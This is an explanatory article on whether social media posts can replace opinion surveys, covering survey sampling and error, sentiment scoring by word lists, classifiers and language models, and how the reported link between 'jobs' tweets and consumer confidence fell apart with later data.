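# Using Social Media Posts in Place of Surveys: What They Can Predict and Where They Fail

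## What does it mean to use posts in place of a survey?

A survey surrogate is a measure that researchers compute from existing social media posts instead of asking a sample of people. Most of the posts come from Twitter, now X. The target is the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, such as approval of a president, the parties' shares of the vote, the number of people who see a doctor about flu, a share price, or the number of people who have lost their jobs. To test the surrogate, the researcher compares it with a benchmark, which is a trusted measurement of the same target, such as a poll, an official statistic or an election result. The idea became popular around 2010, when O'Connor and colleagues compared the tone of tweets with poll results. *Using Social Media To Predict the Future* (Phillips, Dowling and colleagues, 2017) reports, from a loose keyword count, that nearly 20,000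 articles touching on social media, data and prediction appeared in 2015 alone.

### How a survey works

A survey starts with a population, which is everyone the result should describe, such as all US adults or all registered voters. The surveyor draws a sample from that population, asks each person in it the same questions and tallies the answers. Most of the method's strength comes from how the sample is drawn. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known, non-zero chance of selection. For a typical survey by Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, that chance is about 1 in 26,000, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The figure comes from dividing some 260 million adults by a standing panel of about 10,000. Pew turns volunteers away because they would probably be more interested in politics than the average American.

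A survey can give people unequal chances of being selected, as long as the surveyors know those chances. For a large mail survey in 2026, Pew drew addresses from the US Postal Service's list and deliberately took more than a proportional share from some neighbourhoods. According to Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026), heavily Hispanic areas with low levels of education hold 1.4% of the addresses but made up 9.5% of the sample. A household there was nearly seven times as likely as the average household to be sent the survey. Because the surveyors know this, they can remove the distortion by giving each reply from those areas correspondingly less weight. Researchers can't do this with a collection of tweets, because nobody knows how likely a given citizen is to appear in it.

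Random selection also lets the surveyor calculate how far a result may stray through luck alone. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give some answer, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

If 50% of 1,000 randomly chosen respondents give a particular answer, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.031, or ±3.1 percentage points. About 95 in 100 such samples would land within 3.1 points of the true figure. Halving the margin takes four times as many people. The same formula gives ±0.1 points for a million posts, but that margin is meaningless because the formula assumes a random sample, which the posts are not.

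Even for a proper survey, the formula slightly understates the error. It would give Pew's mail survey of 5,511 respondents a margin of ±1.3 points, but weighting some replies more than others reduces precision. After weighting, the sample carried about as much information as 2,994 people drawn with equal chances, and the margin was ±1.8. That margin also covers only chance in who is selected. Pew Research Center estimates that the real margin is often about double the reported one, after allowing for people who could not have been selected, people who did not answer and questions that mismeasure. Wording alone can change a result a lot, though anyone can look up what a poll asked. In a 1994 example from Keeter's *Polling course overview*, 55% of Americans agreed that military strength was the best way to ensure peace, but only 36% took that view in another poll that offered good diplomacy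 as the alternative.

Nonresponse is the failure to get answers from people in the sample. It widens the margin of error and, more seriously, biases the results when the people who don't answer differ from those who do in the thing being measured. Brookings' *Why did people stop responding to federal economic surveys?* gives the example of young people, who are both less likely to answer and more likely to be unemployed, so an uncorrected survey would understate unemployment. Weighting fixes this if the surveyor knows how many young people there are. A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics warns that response rates "don't relate well to nonresponse bias". Brookings describes a study that matched a government survey to tax records and found no such bias in incomes before the COVID-19 pandemic. Since 2020, however, nonresponse has pushed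 the survey's income estimates too high, and the Census Bureau has had to issue adjusted weights.

### Why researchers wanted a substitute

Response rates to US telephone surveys fell from over 35% in the 1990s to 6% in 2018. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) cites this decline as one reason to seek alternatives to polls. Survey panels also have low response rates, though the share of invited members who respond can obscure this. In a July 2026 poll by AP-NORC, a partnership of the Associated Press and a research institute, 29.7% of invited panel members completed the survey. But only 24.9% of the households approached had joined the panel, so the cumulative response rate, the product of the two, was 7.4% (AP-NORC, *July 2026 Methodology*, 2026). In a Pew survey in May and June 2026, 87% of invited panel members answered, but the cumulative rate was 3% (Pew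 Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026).

Government surveys have far higher response rates, but those are falling too. The Current Population Survey, which produces the US unemployment rate, had a response rate of 64% in November 2025, the lowest in recent history according to Brookings. That month was unusually bad, since a government shutdown had just ended and the rate had dropped by almost 5 points since September. But the rate had already fallen below 70% in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *More than Missing Data* (2026). Experts who spoke to GAO, the congressional watchdog, for its *Federal Statistics* (2026) named falling response rates as a risk to the quality of the jobs data.

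Persuading reluctant people to answer surveys costs money. Pew put two dollar bills in each of 19,860 envelopes, later sent a five-dollar bill to households that had not replied, and paid ten dollars for each completed questionnaire. The two-dollar and ten-dollar payments alone came to about $95,000, not counting postage, printing or wages, and the response rate was 30%. Telephone polls also require many hours of paid work for few interviews. Doyle (2026) reports in *Another sign of rapidly expanding political map* that in at least one region, many of a large firm's callers were completing one interview per shift, and sometimes none. Dimock (2026) points out in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* that the rising price of good polls has left fewer of them relative to cheap polls of volunteers, and some states have no reliable polling at all.

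The complaint that surveys are slow applies to some more than others. Pew's mail survey was in the field for twenty weeks, from 30 January to 18 June, but Fox News (2026) typically interviews about 1,200 registered voters in four days, calling each unanswered number six times on average. The case for a faster source is stronger for official statistics. The Current Population Survey approaches about 60,000 households a month, but interviewers generally ask about the week containing the 12th, according to BLS's *CPS Response Rates*. Someone who loses a job on the 20th will not be counted as unemployed until the following month's survey.

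Posts, by contrast, already exist and cost little or nothing to collect. They appear within seconds of an event, and researchers can also collect posts from last year, whereas pollsters can't go back and survey the opinions people held then.

### What a post is, and what researchers do with it

A microblog is a blog for very short messages, and Twitter is the best-known example. A post typically comes with a username, text, a date and time, links to other users, and perhaps a location that the user has typed in, according to *Social Media in Public Opinion Research* (Murphy, Link and colleagues, 2014), a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the US pollsters' professional body. It often comes without the author's age, sex or income, so researchers have to infer these, as well as whether the text is favourable or hostile. They usually collect posts through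 a platform's API, which lets a program request every available post that matches certain search terms.

Researchers can also use a platform to run an ordinary survey, by recruiting people through Facebook advertisements or by posting a link to a questionnaire. That changes where the respondents come from, but they still answer questions that a researcher wrote. When researchers use existing posts instead, people have written what they liked, when they liked, and the researcher has to work out afterwards which question, if any, they were answering. A person who has never posted about the president leaves no record at all, whereas a survey could have recorded "don't know". Murphy and colleagues see an advantage in using existing posts, because people behave differently when they know someone is studying them, and people who post have no interviewer to please. This advantage may be limited,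 because posts are public, and the same report warns that stigma and the wish to look good keep people from being candid there as well.

Adding posts to a survey is much more modest than replacing the survey with them. Squiers and colleagues (2011) combined a survey of women aged 40 to 74 with an analysis of posts from around the time of a controversy over new breast cancer screening advice. They could use the survey to describe the women and the posts to follow the argument. The polling company YouGov tried to combine the two more closely by analysing what appeared in the Twitter and Facebook feeds of people already on its panel, whose age, sex and earlier survey answers it knew.

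A substitute for a survey has to produce the right number by itself. In 2014 Murphy and colleagues did not think posts could do that, and called them "a source of insights rather than point estimates". Two years later Frederick Conrad, a survey methodologist, said in University of Michigan's *Assessing new ways to measure public opinion* (2016) that enthusiasm for either use was not yet based on a solid understanding of how people come to answer surveys or write tweets. The health studies that Murphy and colleagues reviewed, including those meant to test whether posts could replace surveys, all used existing survey data to judge their success. But a substitute is only useful if it stays accurate before survey data are available or in places surveys do not cover, where errors are hardest to notice.

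### Nowcasts, forecasts and matches found afterwards

A nowcast estimates a target's current value before the official figure comes out, such as this week's flu visits when the health agency won't publish them until next week. A forecast estimates a future value, such as next month's flu visits or the result of an upcoming election. Phillips and colleagues argue that forecasting is generally harder, so forecasts should not be expected to do better than nowcasts.

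How well posts predict something also depends on how much the people posting know about it. Researchers have used tweets to work out when a football match would take place, to within eight hours, up to six days ahead. Fans, players and journalists all know the kick-off time and talk about it. Other researchers tried to pick the winners at the 2014 World Cup from Twitter, but fans didn't know who would win, and the predictions were no better than chance in the early matches.

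Many published "predictions" are made after the result is known, so they are neither nowcasts nor forecasts. The researcher collects old posts and shows that they match the result. Murphy and colleagues cite Daniel Gayo-Avello, who reviewed attempts to predict elections from Twitter and complained that every study he could find had made its prediction after the election. An analyst must choose search words, dates and a way of scoring the text, and one who knows the result can easily settle on choices that happen to fit it, even without being dishonest. If someone tests twenty unrelated series against a benchmark at the usual 5% significance level, on average one will pass by chance. A match found afterwards is a reason to try a real forecast, with the method fixed and published in advance.

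### Measuring how well posts match the target

Studies measure agreement between a surrogate and its benchmark in several ways, and the same surrogate can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

Correlation, written *r*, runs from −1 to +1 and describes how closely two series rise and fall together. Suppose a president's approval in a poll is 40, 42, 44 and 46% in four successive weeks, while a score computed from posts is 10, 12, 11 and 15. The poll's differences from its average of 43 are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The score's differences from its average of 12 are −2, 0, −1 and 3. Multiplying these pair by pair and adding gives 6 + 0 − 1 + 9 = 14. The squared differences add up to 20 for the poll and 14 for the score, and the square root of 20 × 14 is 16.7. Dividing 14 by 16.7 gives *r* = 0.84.

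That correlation is high, but the score can't be read directly as the president's approval rating. The score was 15 when approval was 46%, and adding 30 to every score would leave *r* unchanged. To estimate approval from the score, the researcher must first fit a conversion using weeks for which a poll exists.

Where the surrogate and the benchmark are in the same units, one can simply look at the misses. Here is an invented election with four parties:

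| Party | Estimate from posts (%) | Result (%) | Miss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 35 | +1 |
| B | 30 | 29 | +1 |
| C | 20 | 19 | +1 |
| D | 14 | 17 | −3 |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction: (1 + 1 + 1 + 3) / 4 = 1.5 points. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares each miss, averages the squares and takes the square root: √((1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4) = √3, or about 1.7 points. RMSE is higher because squaring gives the 3-point miss more weight. If the estimate had missed every party by 1.5 points, both measures would be 1.5. Neither measure shows whether the estimate put the right party first, and in a close race an estimate with an MAE of 1.5 points can easily put the wrong party first.

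None of these numbers shows what the posts are measuring. Construct validity is whether a measure captures what it is supposed to measure, and not something else that sometimes moves with it. Murphy and colleagues ask how researchers can know that posts "mean what we think they mean", or that individual people wrote them at all, given automated accounts and users paid to post. Their report cites a 2011 study of drug use as an example. Talk about drugs on social media can rise and fall with actual use, but the correlations were rather weak, and the two signals reflected different phenomena. People may mention a drug because they took it, because a film featured it or because a celebrity was arrested with it. If the film and the arrest happen to fall in months when use is also rising, posts will correlate with use, but the correlation will weaken once another film comes out in a month when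 use isn't rising.

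## How are posts turned into a daily number?

To compare posts with a poll, researchers first reduce millions of messages to a series of numbers, usually one per day. They choose search words, collect the posts that contain them, discard irrelevant ones, classify the rest and combine each day's results into a score. Then they usually average the scores over several days, shift the series in time if it seems to lead or lag the poll, and fit it to the poll results. O'Connor, Balasubramanyan and colleagues (2010), in *From Tweets to Polls*, used a very simple version of this procedure to compare tweets from 2008 and 2009 with telephone polls.

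### Choosing search words and collecting posts

O'Connor and colleagues tried three search words to find tweets whose tone would track Gallup's daily poll of economic confidence. The tone of tweets containing "jobs" had a correlation of 0.73 with the poll, compared with 0.10 for "job" and 0.07 for "economy". The researchers read some of the tweets but could not work out why the results differed so much. Phrases like "good job", which sound positive but have nothing to do with employment, may partly explain the low correlation for "job". Few people would have guessed in advance that "jobs" would work so much better than "economy". The researchers reported all three results, so readers can see how much depended on the choice of word.

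People's names are less ambiguous than words like "job", but software still misses some. *Performance Comparison of Crowdworkers and NLP Tools on Named-Entity Recognition* (2020) tested programs on 1,000 tweets about four US presidential candidates, and one commercial program recognised the candidates correctly only 77% of the time. A search can also miss people who discuss the topic using different words. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions* (Rashid, 2026) used a language model to expand the list of search terms and collected 15,619 Reddit posts and comments. But each added term can also bring in irrelevant posts.

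Another problem is that the number of posts changes over time. O'Connor and colleagues had a billion tweets, but the daily count ranged from 100,000 to 7 million because Twitter's message volume grew fiftyfold in two years. A raw count of tweets about jobs would have soared even if interest in jobs had stayed the same. Dividing by each day's total removes that growth, but it doesn't correct for differences between new and old users. Some topics had only a few hundred tweets a day early on, so the early scores were also noisier.

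A researcher can instead follow a fixed set of accounts. In *Sentiment Aggregate Functions for Political Opinion Polling using Microblog Streams*, Saleiro, Gomes and Soares (2018) collected tweets from 100,000 users they had classified as Portuguese. This keeps foreigners and sudden waves of new users out of the data, but the set gradually goes out of date.

### Discarding irrelevant posts

Gayo-Avello (2012), in *A meta-analysis of state-of-the-art electoral prediction from Twitter data*, distinguishes three kinds of cleaning: keeping only people who could vote in the election, removing spam and propaganda, and correcting for the demographics of Twitter users. Most of the studies reviewed did none of these. Only two took the basic step of limiting their data to users in the area where the election was held.

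It isn't always obvious which posts to discard. A retweet, which forwards someone else's message, might endorse that message or just pass on news. O'Connor and colleagues left open whether to count retweets and news headlines. Keeping them can let one widely shared headline dominate a day's score, but dropping them excludes people who express their views mainly by forwarding other people's posts.

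### Deciding what to count

The simplest measure is mention share, the number of posts naming one party or person divided by the number naming any of those being compared. It requires no judgement about tone, but it also counts posts by people who dislike the politician they name. In O'Connor and colleagues' data, the number of tweets naming John McCain, averaged over 15 days, correlated at 0.74 with poll support for his opponent, Barack Obama. O'Connor and colleagues suggested that both names became more common when there was election news, and that most of the news in 2008 was good for Obama.

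Counting unique users instead of posts stops a few very active accounts from dominating the daily number. Suppose 10 accounts write a total of 60 posts about party A, and 40 other accounts write one post each about party B. Party A has 60% of the posts but 20% of the users. One person can still run several accounts, and an account that mentions both parties must be counted for both or assigned to one.

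A sentiment score measures how positive or negative the posts are. A self-disclosure measure counts posts in which people report something about themselves, such as "I lost my job today". The classifier JoblessBERT, for example, looks for people who say they are unemployed. Such posts are much more direct evidence of unemployment than gloomy remarks about the economy. But software has to exclude jokes, old events and posts about other people, and the count also depends on how willing people are to disclose bad news.

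### How software judges a post

The oldest method uses a word list. O'Connor and colleagues used one with about 1,600 positive and 1,200 negative words. They counted a tweet as positive if it contained any positive word and as negative if it contained any negative word, so a tweet could be both. The list included "will" as a weakly positive noun, as in "the will to win", so the program marked thousands of tweets as positive because they used "will" as a verb. Removing this and other problem words made little difference to the results. The list also missed slang, unusual spellings and emoticons, which are common on Twitter.

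VADER, a popular tool from 2014, combines a word list designed for social media with rules for negation and emphasis. It scores each text from −1 to +1. *Public Attitudes Toward ChatGPT on Twitter* (2023) uses the developers' recommended cut-offs, which class a score of 0.05 or more as positive, −0.05 or less as negative and anything in between as neutral.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Twitter-roBERTa's developers first trained a language model on 124 million tweets so that it would learn how people write there, then trained it further on tweets labelled by sentiment. Unlike a plain word list, it can use a word's context. But a classifier also learns any mistakes in its labels. *Is the Platform Part of the Measurement?* (2026) describes two classifiers trained on labels from VADER. They gave the same label to 88% of 255,446 comments, but their scores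 measure how well they reproduce VADER's labels and provide little evidence of whether a person would agree.

Large language models can label posts using only written instructions, perhaps with a few examples. Those instructions become part of the definition of sentiment. In *Beyond What Is Visible* (2026), a study of tweets during crises, the instructions are to label a tweet negative if it conveys fear, loss or danger, even when it also contains facts, and neutral if the right label is uncertain. A calm tweet about a house burning down would therefore be negative, which is sensible for measuring distress but not for measuring what people think of the fire service.

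*Stay Tuned*, by Griswold, Robbins and Pollard, treats measuring sentiment and measuring stance as separate tasks. Sentiment is the tone of a text, and stance is the author's position on a particular subject. An angry tweet defending a senator has negative sentiment but a favourable stance towards the senator. In the 2020 test on tweets about presidential candidates, three automated tools correctly judged the sentiment towards the named candidate in only 32%, 43% and 44% of cases, while paid online workers were correct in 75%. Those tools are now old, but users of newer ones still have to specify the person or subject towards which stance is being measured.

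### How well do people and software agree?

Researchers usually test a tool by comparing its labels with people's. Simple percentage agreement can be misleading, because two raters will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. In *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026), a person and a language model each checked 150 tweets for symptoms of depression. The person found symptoms in 74 tweets and the model in 38. They agreed on whether any symptom was present for 64% of the tweets, but two raters labelling at random at the same rates would have agreed on 50%. Kappa was therefore (0.64 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.28, which is low. After the first author settled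 the disagreements, the final count was 50 tweets. An estimate of how common symptoms are would be almost twice as high using the person's labels as using the model's.

*Nobody Truly Agrees on Sentiment* (Weigle, 2026) compared six human raters with three sentiment tools and three language models on 100 tweets. The tools were VADER, TextBlob (another simple program that scores tone) and Twitter-roBERTa, and the language models were Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-120B and Llama-4-Maverick. The human raters had only fair agreement with one another, which usually means a kappa between 0.21 and 0.40. Twitter-roBERTa matched them best. The language models agreed substantially with one another, and moderately to substantially with the humans. Agreement was higher when the choice was only between negative and not negative, or between positive and not positive.

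WS-DL's *A Battle of Opinions* (2025), an earlier report by the same research group on apparently the same tweets, gives detailed results for the people and the three tools. The tweets mentioned part of Khayelitsha, a South African township, and the researchers wanted to know how safe residents felt. Kappa for pairs of human raters ranged from 0.20 to 0.58. On whether a tweet was negative, one pair had a kappa of 0.03, close to what chance would produce. Against the majority vote of the six people, Twitter-roBERTa scored 0.73, VADER 0.40 and TextBlob 0.37. Twitter-roBERTa could agree with the majority better than any two people agreed with each other because a majority vote removes many individual quirks.

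VADER's result is much worse than its published benchmark, which *The Illinois Social Attitudes Aggregate Corpus (ISAAC)* (2026) lists as an F1 score of 0.96 on 4,000 tweets. F1 is high only when a tool finds most of the posts that belong in a category and puts few others in it, and 1 is perfect. F1 and kappa are different measures, but a tool with an F1 of 0.96 would normally have a kappa far above 0.40. So researchers can't assume a tool will be as accurate on a new topic as in its developers' test.

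In a larger test, GPT-4 outperformed Twitter-roBERTa, a version of RoBERTa trained for tweet sentiment. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) used 945 tweets about two US Supreme Court decisions, which three experts had labelled with a kappa of 0.72. On the 907 tweets with every measure available, GPT-4's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the experts' average, compared with 0.66 for Twitter-roBERTa. *Comparison of commercial decoder-only large language models* (2025) also found language models the most accurate in six of seven languages, while an older type of neural network was the most accurate in French. Language models can fail in ways that older tools don't, though. In *JEV versus LLMs*, when Qwen3.8-27B got no examples in its prompt, it replied in full sentences to 941 of the 945 tweets instead of giving a usable label.

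I would expect the newest models to do better still on clear cases, but many posts have no agreed answer.

In Rashid's study, two experts gave the same label to only 59% of the posts before discussing them (κ = 0.34). The best of ten models, Gemini-3-Flash, had an F1 of 0.66 on 150 test posts, and over half of its errors were on posts where the experts had disagreed. Gemini agreed with GPT-OSS on 92% of a set of unlabelled posts but only 46% of comments. If the mix of posts and comments changes from month to month, the score may change with it.

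Agreement between programs is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because programs can make the same mistakes. Bojić, Zagovora and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing large language models and human annotators in latent content analysis*, found that language models judged sentiment more consistently than 33 human annotators, but consistent judgements can still be wrong. *Sentiment Analysis of the COVID-related r/Depression Posts* (2021) used as its benchmark the 7,516 texts, out of 11,807, on which VADER and TextBlob agreed. This avoided labelling by hand but left out the texts that were probably hardest to judge.

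The rating scale also affects how closely a language model's ratings match human ones. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), models' sentiment ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.95, and the correlations were lowest on three-point scales. Researchers therefore need to check their exact model, prompt and scale on some hand-labelled posts from their own collection. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for deciding whether a model can replace human annotators, which needs only a modest number of labelled examples.

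### Do the errors cancel out?

O'Connor and colleagues accepted that their word list misjudged many tweets. They argued that this mattered little because they were measuring the public's average mood, and errors would cancel out over thousands of tweets. But they noted that the errors won't cancel out if they are related to opinion, for instance because some groups write in dialects that are harder to analyse.

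The argument can work for correlations even when constant errors make the level badly wrong. Suppose the word "great" appears in 60% of positive posts and 10% of negative ones, and a program calls a post positive whenever it contains "great". If 40% of posts are actually positive, the program will label 0.6 × 40% + 0.1 × 60% = 30% of all posts positive. Collecting a million more posts won't correct this error. But if the true share rises to 60%, the program's figure rises to 40%, so it still moves in the right direction.

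The Hopkins–King method, which the political scientists Daniel Hopkins and Gary King published in 2010, estimates the level directly without classifying each post. People label a sample of posts, and the researcher measures how often words occur in each category. In the example, "great" appears in 30% of the new posts, so the positive share *p* has to satisfy

0.6*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.3

which gives *p* = 0.4, the correct answer. The real method does this with many combinations of words and several categories at once. The labelled sample doesn't need to have the same share of positive posts as the new collection, but people in each category must use words in the same way in both.

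That assumption can fail. Suppose sarcasm spreads and "great" now appears in 30% of negative posts, while the true positive share stays at 40%. The word will then appear in 42% of all posts. The simple program's figure will rise from 30% to 42%, and the Hopkins–King calculation, still using the old labels, will give 64%. Correcting this requires labeling new posts regularly.

### Three ways to calculate a day's score

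Once the posts have labels, the researcher has to combine them. Three common formulas are positive/negative, which O'Connor and colleagues used, (positive − negative)/total, and positive/(positive + negative). Here are two invented days with 1,000 posts each:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive posts | 300 | 150 |
| Negative posts | 200 | 100 |
| Neutral posts | 500 | 750 |
| Positive / negative | 1.5 | 1.5 |
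| (Positive − negative) / total | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Positive / (positive + negative) | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Only the second formula gives a different score on the second day, because only that formula includes neutral posts. The fall from 0.10 to 0.05 is informative if there are more neutral posts because people have lost interest or become undecided, but not if news sites have posted 250 more headlines. Prompting a language model to choose neutral when unsure will also pull the second formula's score towards zero.

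The first and third formulas always rise and fall together, but they can give different impressions when averaged over several days. Suppose there are twice as many positive posts as negative on Monday, and the reverse on Tuesday. The first formula gives ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, so the two days look positive overall even though they balance. The third formula gives 0.67 and 0.33, which average 0.5, correctly showing an even balance. Taking the logarithm of the ratio before averaging also solves the problem.

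Ratios are also unstable when one of the counts is small. Saleiro and colleagues collected 232,979 tweets about Portuguese party leaders, and their classifier found only 782 positive ones. The leader of the CDS party had 51 positive mentions in 29 months, fewer than two a month, so a single misjudged tweet could greatly change a monthly ratio. The classifier's accuracy was over 80%, but when positive tweets are this rare, we can learn almost nothing from that figure about how well it finds them.

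Saleiro and colleagues tried about two dozen formulas, including mention share, positive/negative and (positive − negative)/total, to estimate Portuguese poll results. Different formulas contributed most at different times, but the size of the error hardly changed. Their data therefore gave no reason to prefer any one formula overall.

### Smoothing, shifting and fitting

Daily scores jump about. O'Connor and colleagues' ratio for "jobs" sometimes reached 10, though it was usually below 5. To smooth the series, they replaced each day's score with the average of the last *k* days:

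smoothed score = (today's score + the previous *k* − 1 days' scores) / *k*

A seven-day average also removes the weekly cycle that arises because people tweet more about these topics on weekdays. But smoothing delays and spreads out real changes. If the score is 1.5 every day except one day at 3, the seven-day average rises to 1.71 and stays there for a week.

More smoothing also tends to raise the correlation. With averages over 7, 15 and 30 days, the highest correlations between "jobs" tweets and the Gallup poll were 0.72, 0.76 and 0.79. Smoothing may raise the correlation by removing noise, but the increase could also be a coincidence. Two years contain only about 24 separate 30-day periods, and two slow-moving series can easily move in the same direction for unrelated reasons.

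The researcher may then apply a lag, comparing today's posts with a poll taken *L* days later. If the correlation is highest when the posts come first, the posts may give early warning of changes in opinion. O'Connor and colleagues got their best match with the University of Michigan's monthly consumer survey, a correlation of 0.64, by shifting the tweets 50 days. It is hard to say why tweets should run 50 days ahead of survey answers. Trying many lags and smoothing windows also makes a chance match more likely, and later researchers found that the choice of formula and lag could change the published result.

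The last step converts the score into the benchmark's units, usually with a straight line:

estimated poll result = *b* + *a* × smoothed score

The researcher chooses *a* and *b* to make the sum of the squared misses as small as possible. For the four invented weeks used earlier to explain correlation, the best line is approval = 31 + score. The scores of 10, 12, 11 and 15 give estimates of 41, 43, 42 and 46%, compared with actual approval of 40, 42, 44 and 46%. These small misses don't prove that the line will work in week five, because the researcher chose it using the same four weeks.

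A fairer test fits the line only to past data, estimates the next value, then moves forward and repeats. It should also compare the estimates with a simple alternative, such as assuming the next poll will match the last one. Saleiro and colleagues did both for the monthly polls of 2013. The better of their two statistical methods, using tweets alone, missed the parties' poll results by an average of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 0.61 for repeating the previous month's poll.

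## Can posts track public opinion between elections?

Between elections there are no votes to count, so researchers compare posts with polls. In 2010, O'Connor and colleagues reported that the tone of tweets containing the word "jobs" closely followed consumer confidence in 2008 and 2009. Researchers have returned to this finding more often than any other. The match became much weaker when they added later years, and even in the original years it could vanish if they calculated the tone score differently.

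### The "jobs" tweets of 2008 and 2009

Consumer confidence is how optimistic people feel about the economy and their own finances. The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment combines answers to five questions that interviewers ask several hundred people each month. One question is whether the respondent's family is better or worse off than a year ago, and another is whether the country will have good or bad times financially over the next twelve months. Gallup's Economic Confidence index uses only two questions, both about the national economy, but Gallup asked them every day.

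O'Connor and colleagues compared their smoothed ratio of positive to negative "jobs" tweets with these surveys, and did the same with tweets containing "Obama" and two kinds of political poll:

| Benchmark | Smoothing | Lag | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup economic confidence | 15 days | none | 0.73 |
| Gallup economic confidence | 30 days | best-fitting | 0.79 |
| Michigan index | 30 days | tweets 50 days ahead | 0.64 |
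| Obama's job approval, 2009 | 15 days | none | 0.73 |
| Support for Obama in election polls, 2008 | 7 days | none | −0.08 |

The bottom two rows are based on the same word and the same method, but one correlation is high and the other is practically zero. Obama's approval fell fairly steadily through 2009, and so did the tone of the tweets. The election polls were more complicated, since people could also choose McCain or a third candidate, or say they were undecided. The tone of tweets about McCain rose and fell slightly with the tone of tweets about Obama, although one would expect them to move in opposite directions. The correlation reached 0.44 with a single pollster's results from June to October, but only with a different lag.

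They also tried to predict Gallup's economic index a month ahead, using only past data at each step. Forecasts from tweets had a correlation of 0.775 with the actual results, compared with 0.804 for forecasts from the poll's own latest value. Using both gave 0.810, so adding tweets to the poll barely improved the forecast. For 2008 and early 2009, the tweets' weight in the fitted model was near zero and sometimes negative. The tweets became useful only from mid-2009, when confidence was recovering.

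Brendan O'Connor argued in Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon* (2010) that the web had become so mainstream that it was bound to be "representative somehow of the population", but acknowledged that it was hard to determine who was using it.

### Extending the comparison to 2014

Frederick Conrad, the survey methodologist, and several colleagues at first made the result look even better. In 2015 they reported that, up to 2011, the tone of "jobs" tweets had a correlation of 0.84 with answers to the Michigan question about national business conditions. For the question about the family's own finances it was 0.39. When they added data from 2012 onwards, both correlations became small and negative. (A Michigan index of job losses built from tweets also stopped matching its benchmark, in mid-2014.)

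In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy* (2019), Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues tried to recover the lost relationship between "jobs" tweets and the Michigan survey. They randomly sampled 500 "jobs" tweets per day from January 2008 to June 2014, and obtained daily Michigan results instead of the published monthly ones. With O'Connor's settings, they got a correlation of 0.65 for 2008 and 2009, close to the original 0.64.

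They suspected that job advertisements and irrelevant tweets had drowned out real opinions in later years, so they wrote a program to sort the tweets. Its labels matched human labels for about 75% of a test sample. On average, 8% of the tweets were about news or politics, 28% were about someone's own job, 27% were advertisements and 12% were irrelevant, such as tweets about Steve Jobs. Most of the rest linked to articles and lists.

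If the tweets were measuring economic opinion, those about news and politics should have matched the survey best. Their correlation for 2008 and 2009 was only 0.17, and tweets about people's own jobs had a correlation of −0.23. Advertisements had the highest, at 0.71. There is a possible innocent explanation, which is that employers advertise more, and perhaps more cheerfully, when the economy is improving. But when the researchers switched to a formula that also counts neutral tweets, the correlation for advertisements went from 0.71 to −0.24. (They also point to a correlation of 0.42 for irrelevant tweets, but another of their tables gives 0.19 for what should be the same calculation.)

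That change of formula cut the correlation for all "jobs" tweets together from 0.65 to 0.00, and a third formula gave 0.48. If O'Connor's team had chosen the formula that gave zero, they would have reported that "jobs" tweets did not correlate with the Michigan index. The choice of word list mattered much less, since three different lists gave correlations between 0.56 and 0.66 with the original formula. VADER gave 0.54, but TextBlob gave only 0.18.

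Conrad and colleagues then calculated the correlation separately for each year:

| Scoring tool | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 (to June) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original word list | 0.21 | 0.66 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.41 |
| VADER | −0.18 | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.62 | −0.04 | −0.10 | 0.35 |
| TextBlob | −0.45 | 0.39 | −0.44 | 0.37 | 0.23 | −0.21 | 0.07 |

The correlation jumped up and down from the start, whereas it should have faded gradually if Twitter had slowly filled up with different people or more advertisements. The researchers concluded that the original match and their own later extension of it were probably both coincidences.

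I think that's the most likely explanation, though the yearly figures alone can't establish it. With 30-day smoothing, a year contains only about twelve separate periods, so the correlation would vary a lot from year to year even if there were a modest real relationship. The seven values for the original word list average 0.30, which is consistent with a weak link between the tweets and consumer confidence, but one too weak for the tweets to replace the survey.

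### Why unrelated series match so easily

Suppose a tweet score and a confidence index have these invented values over eight months:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweet score | 10 | 13 | 12 | 15 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 19 |
| Confidence index | 10 | 9 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 13 | 16 | 15 |

The correlation between the score and the index is 0.69, higher than the real correlation for the Michigan index. But from each reading to the next, the score and the index moved in opposite directions. The correlation is high only because both drift upwards, so both are mostly below average early on and mostly above average later. Anything else that grew over those eight months would correlate with the index too. The British statistician Udny Yule wrote about such "nonsense-correlations" in 1926.

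Chance correlations are also common when series are autocorrelated, meaning that each value resembles the one before it. If two unrelated series each contain 730 random daily numbers, their correlation will fall outside ±1.96/√730, or ±0.07, only about one time in twenty. Replacing each value in both series with a 30-day average makes neighbouring values share 29 of their 30 days, so the 730 days provide only about as much information as 36 independent observations. The range then becomes ±1.96/√36, or about ±0.33. Public opinion changes slowly even without smoothing, which widens the range further.

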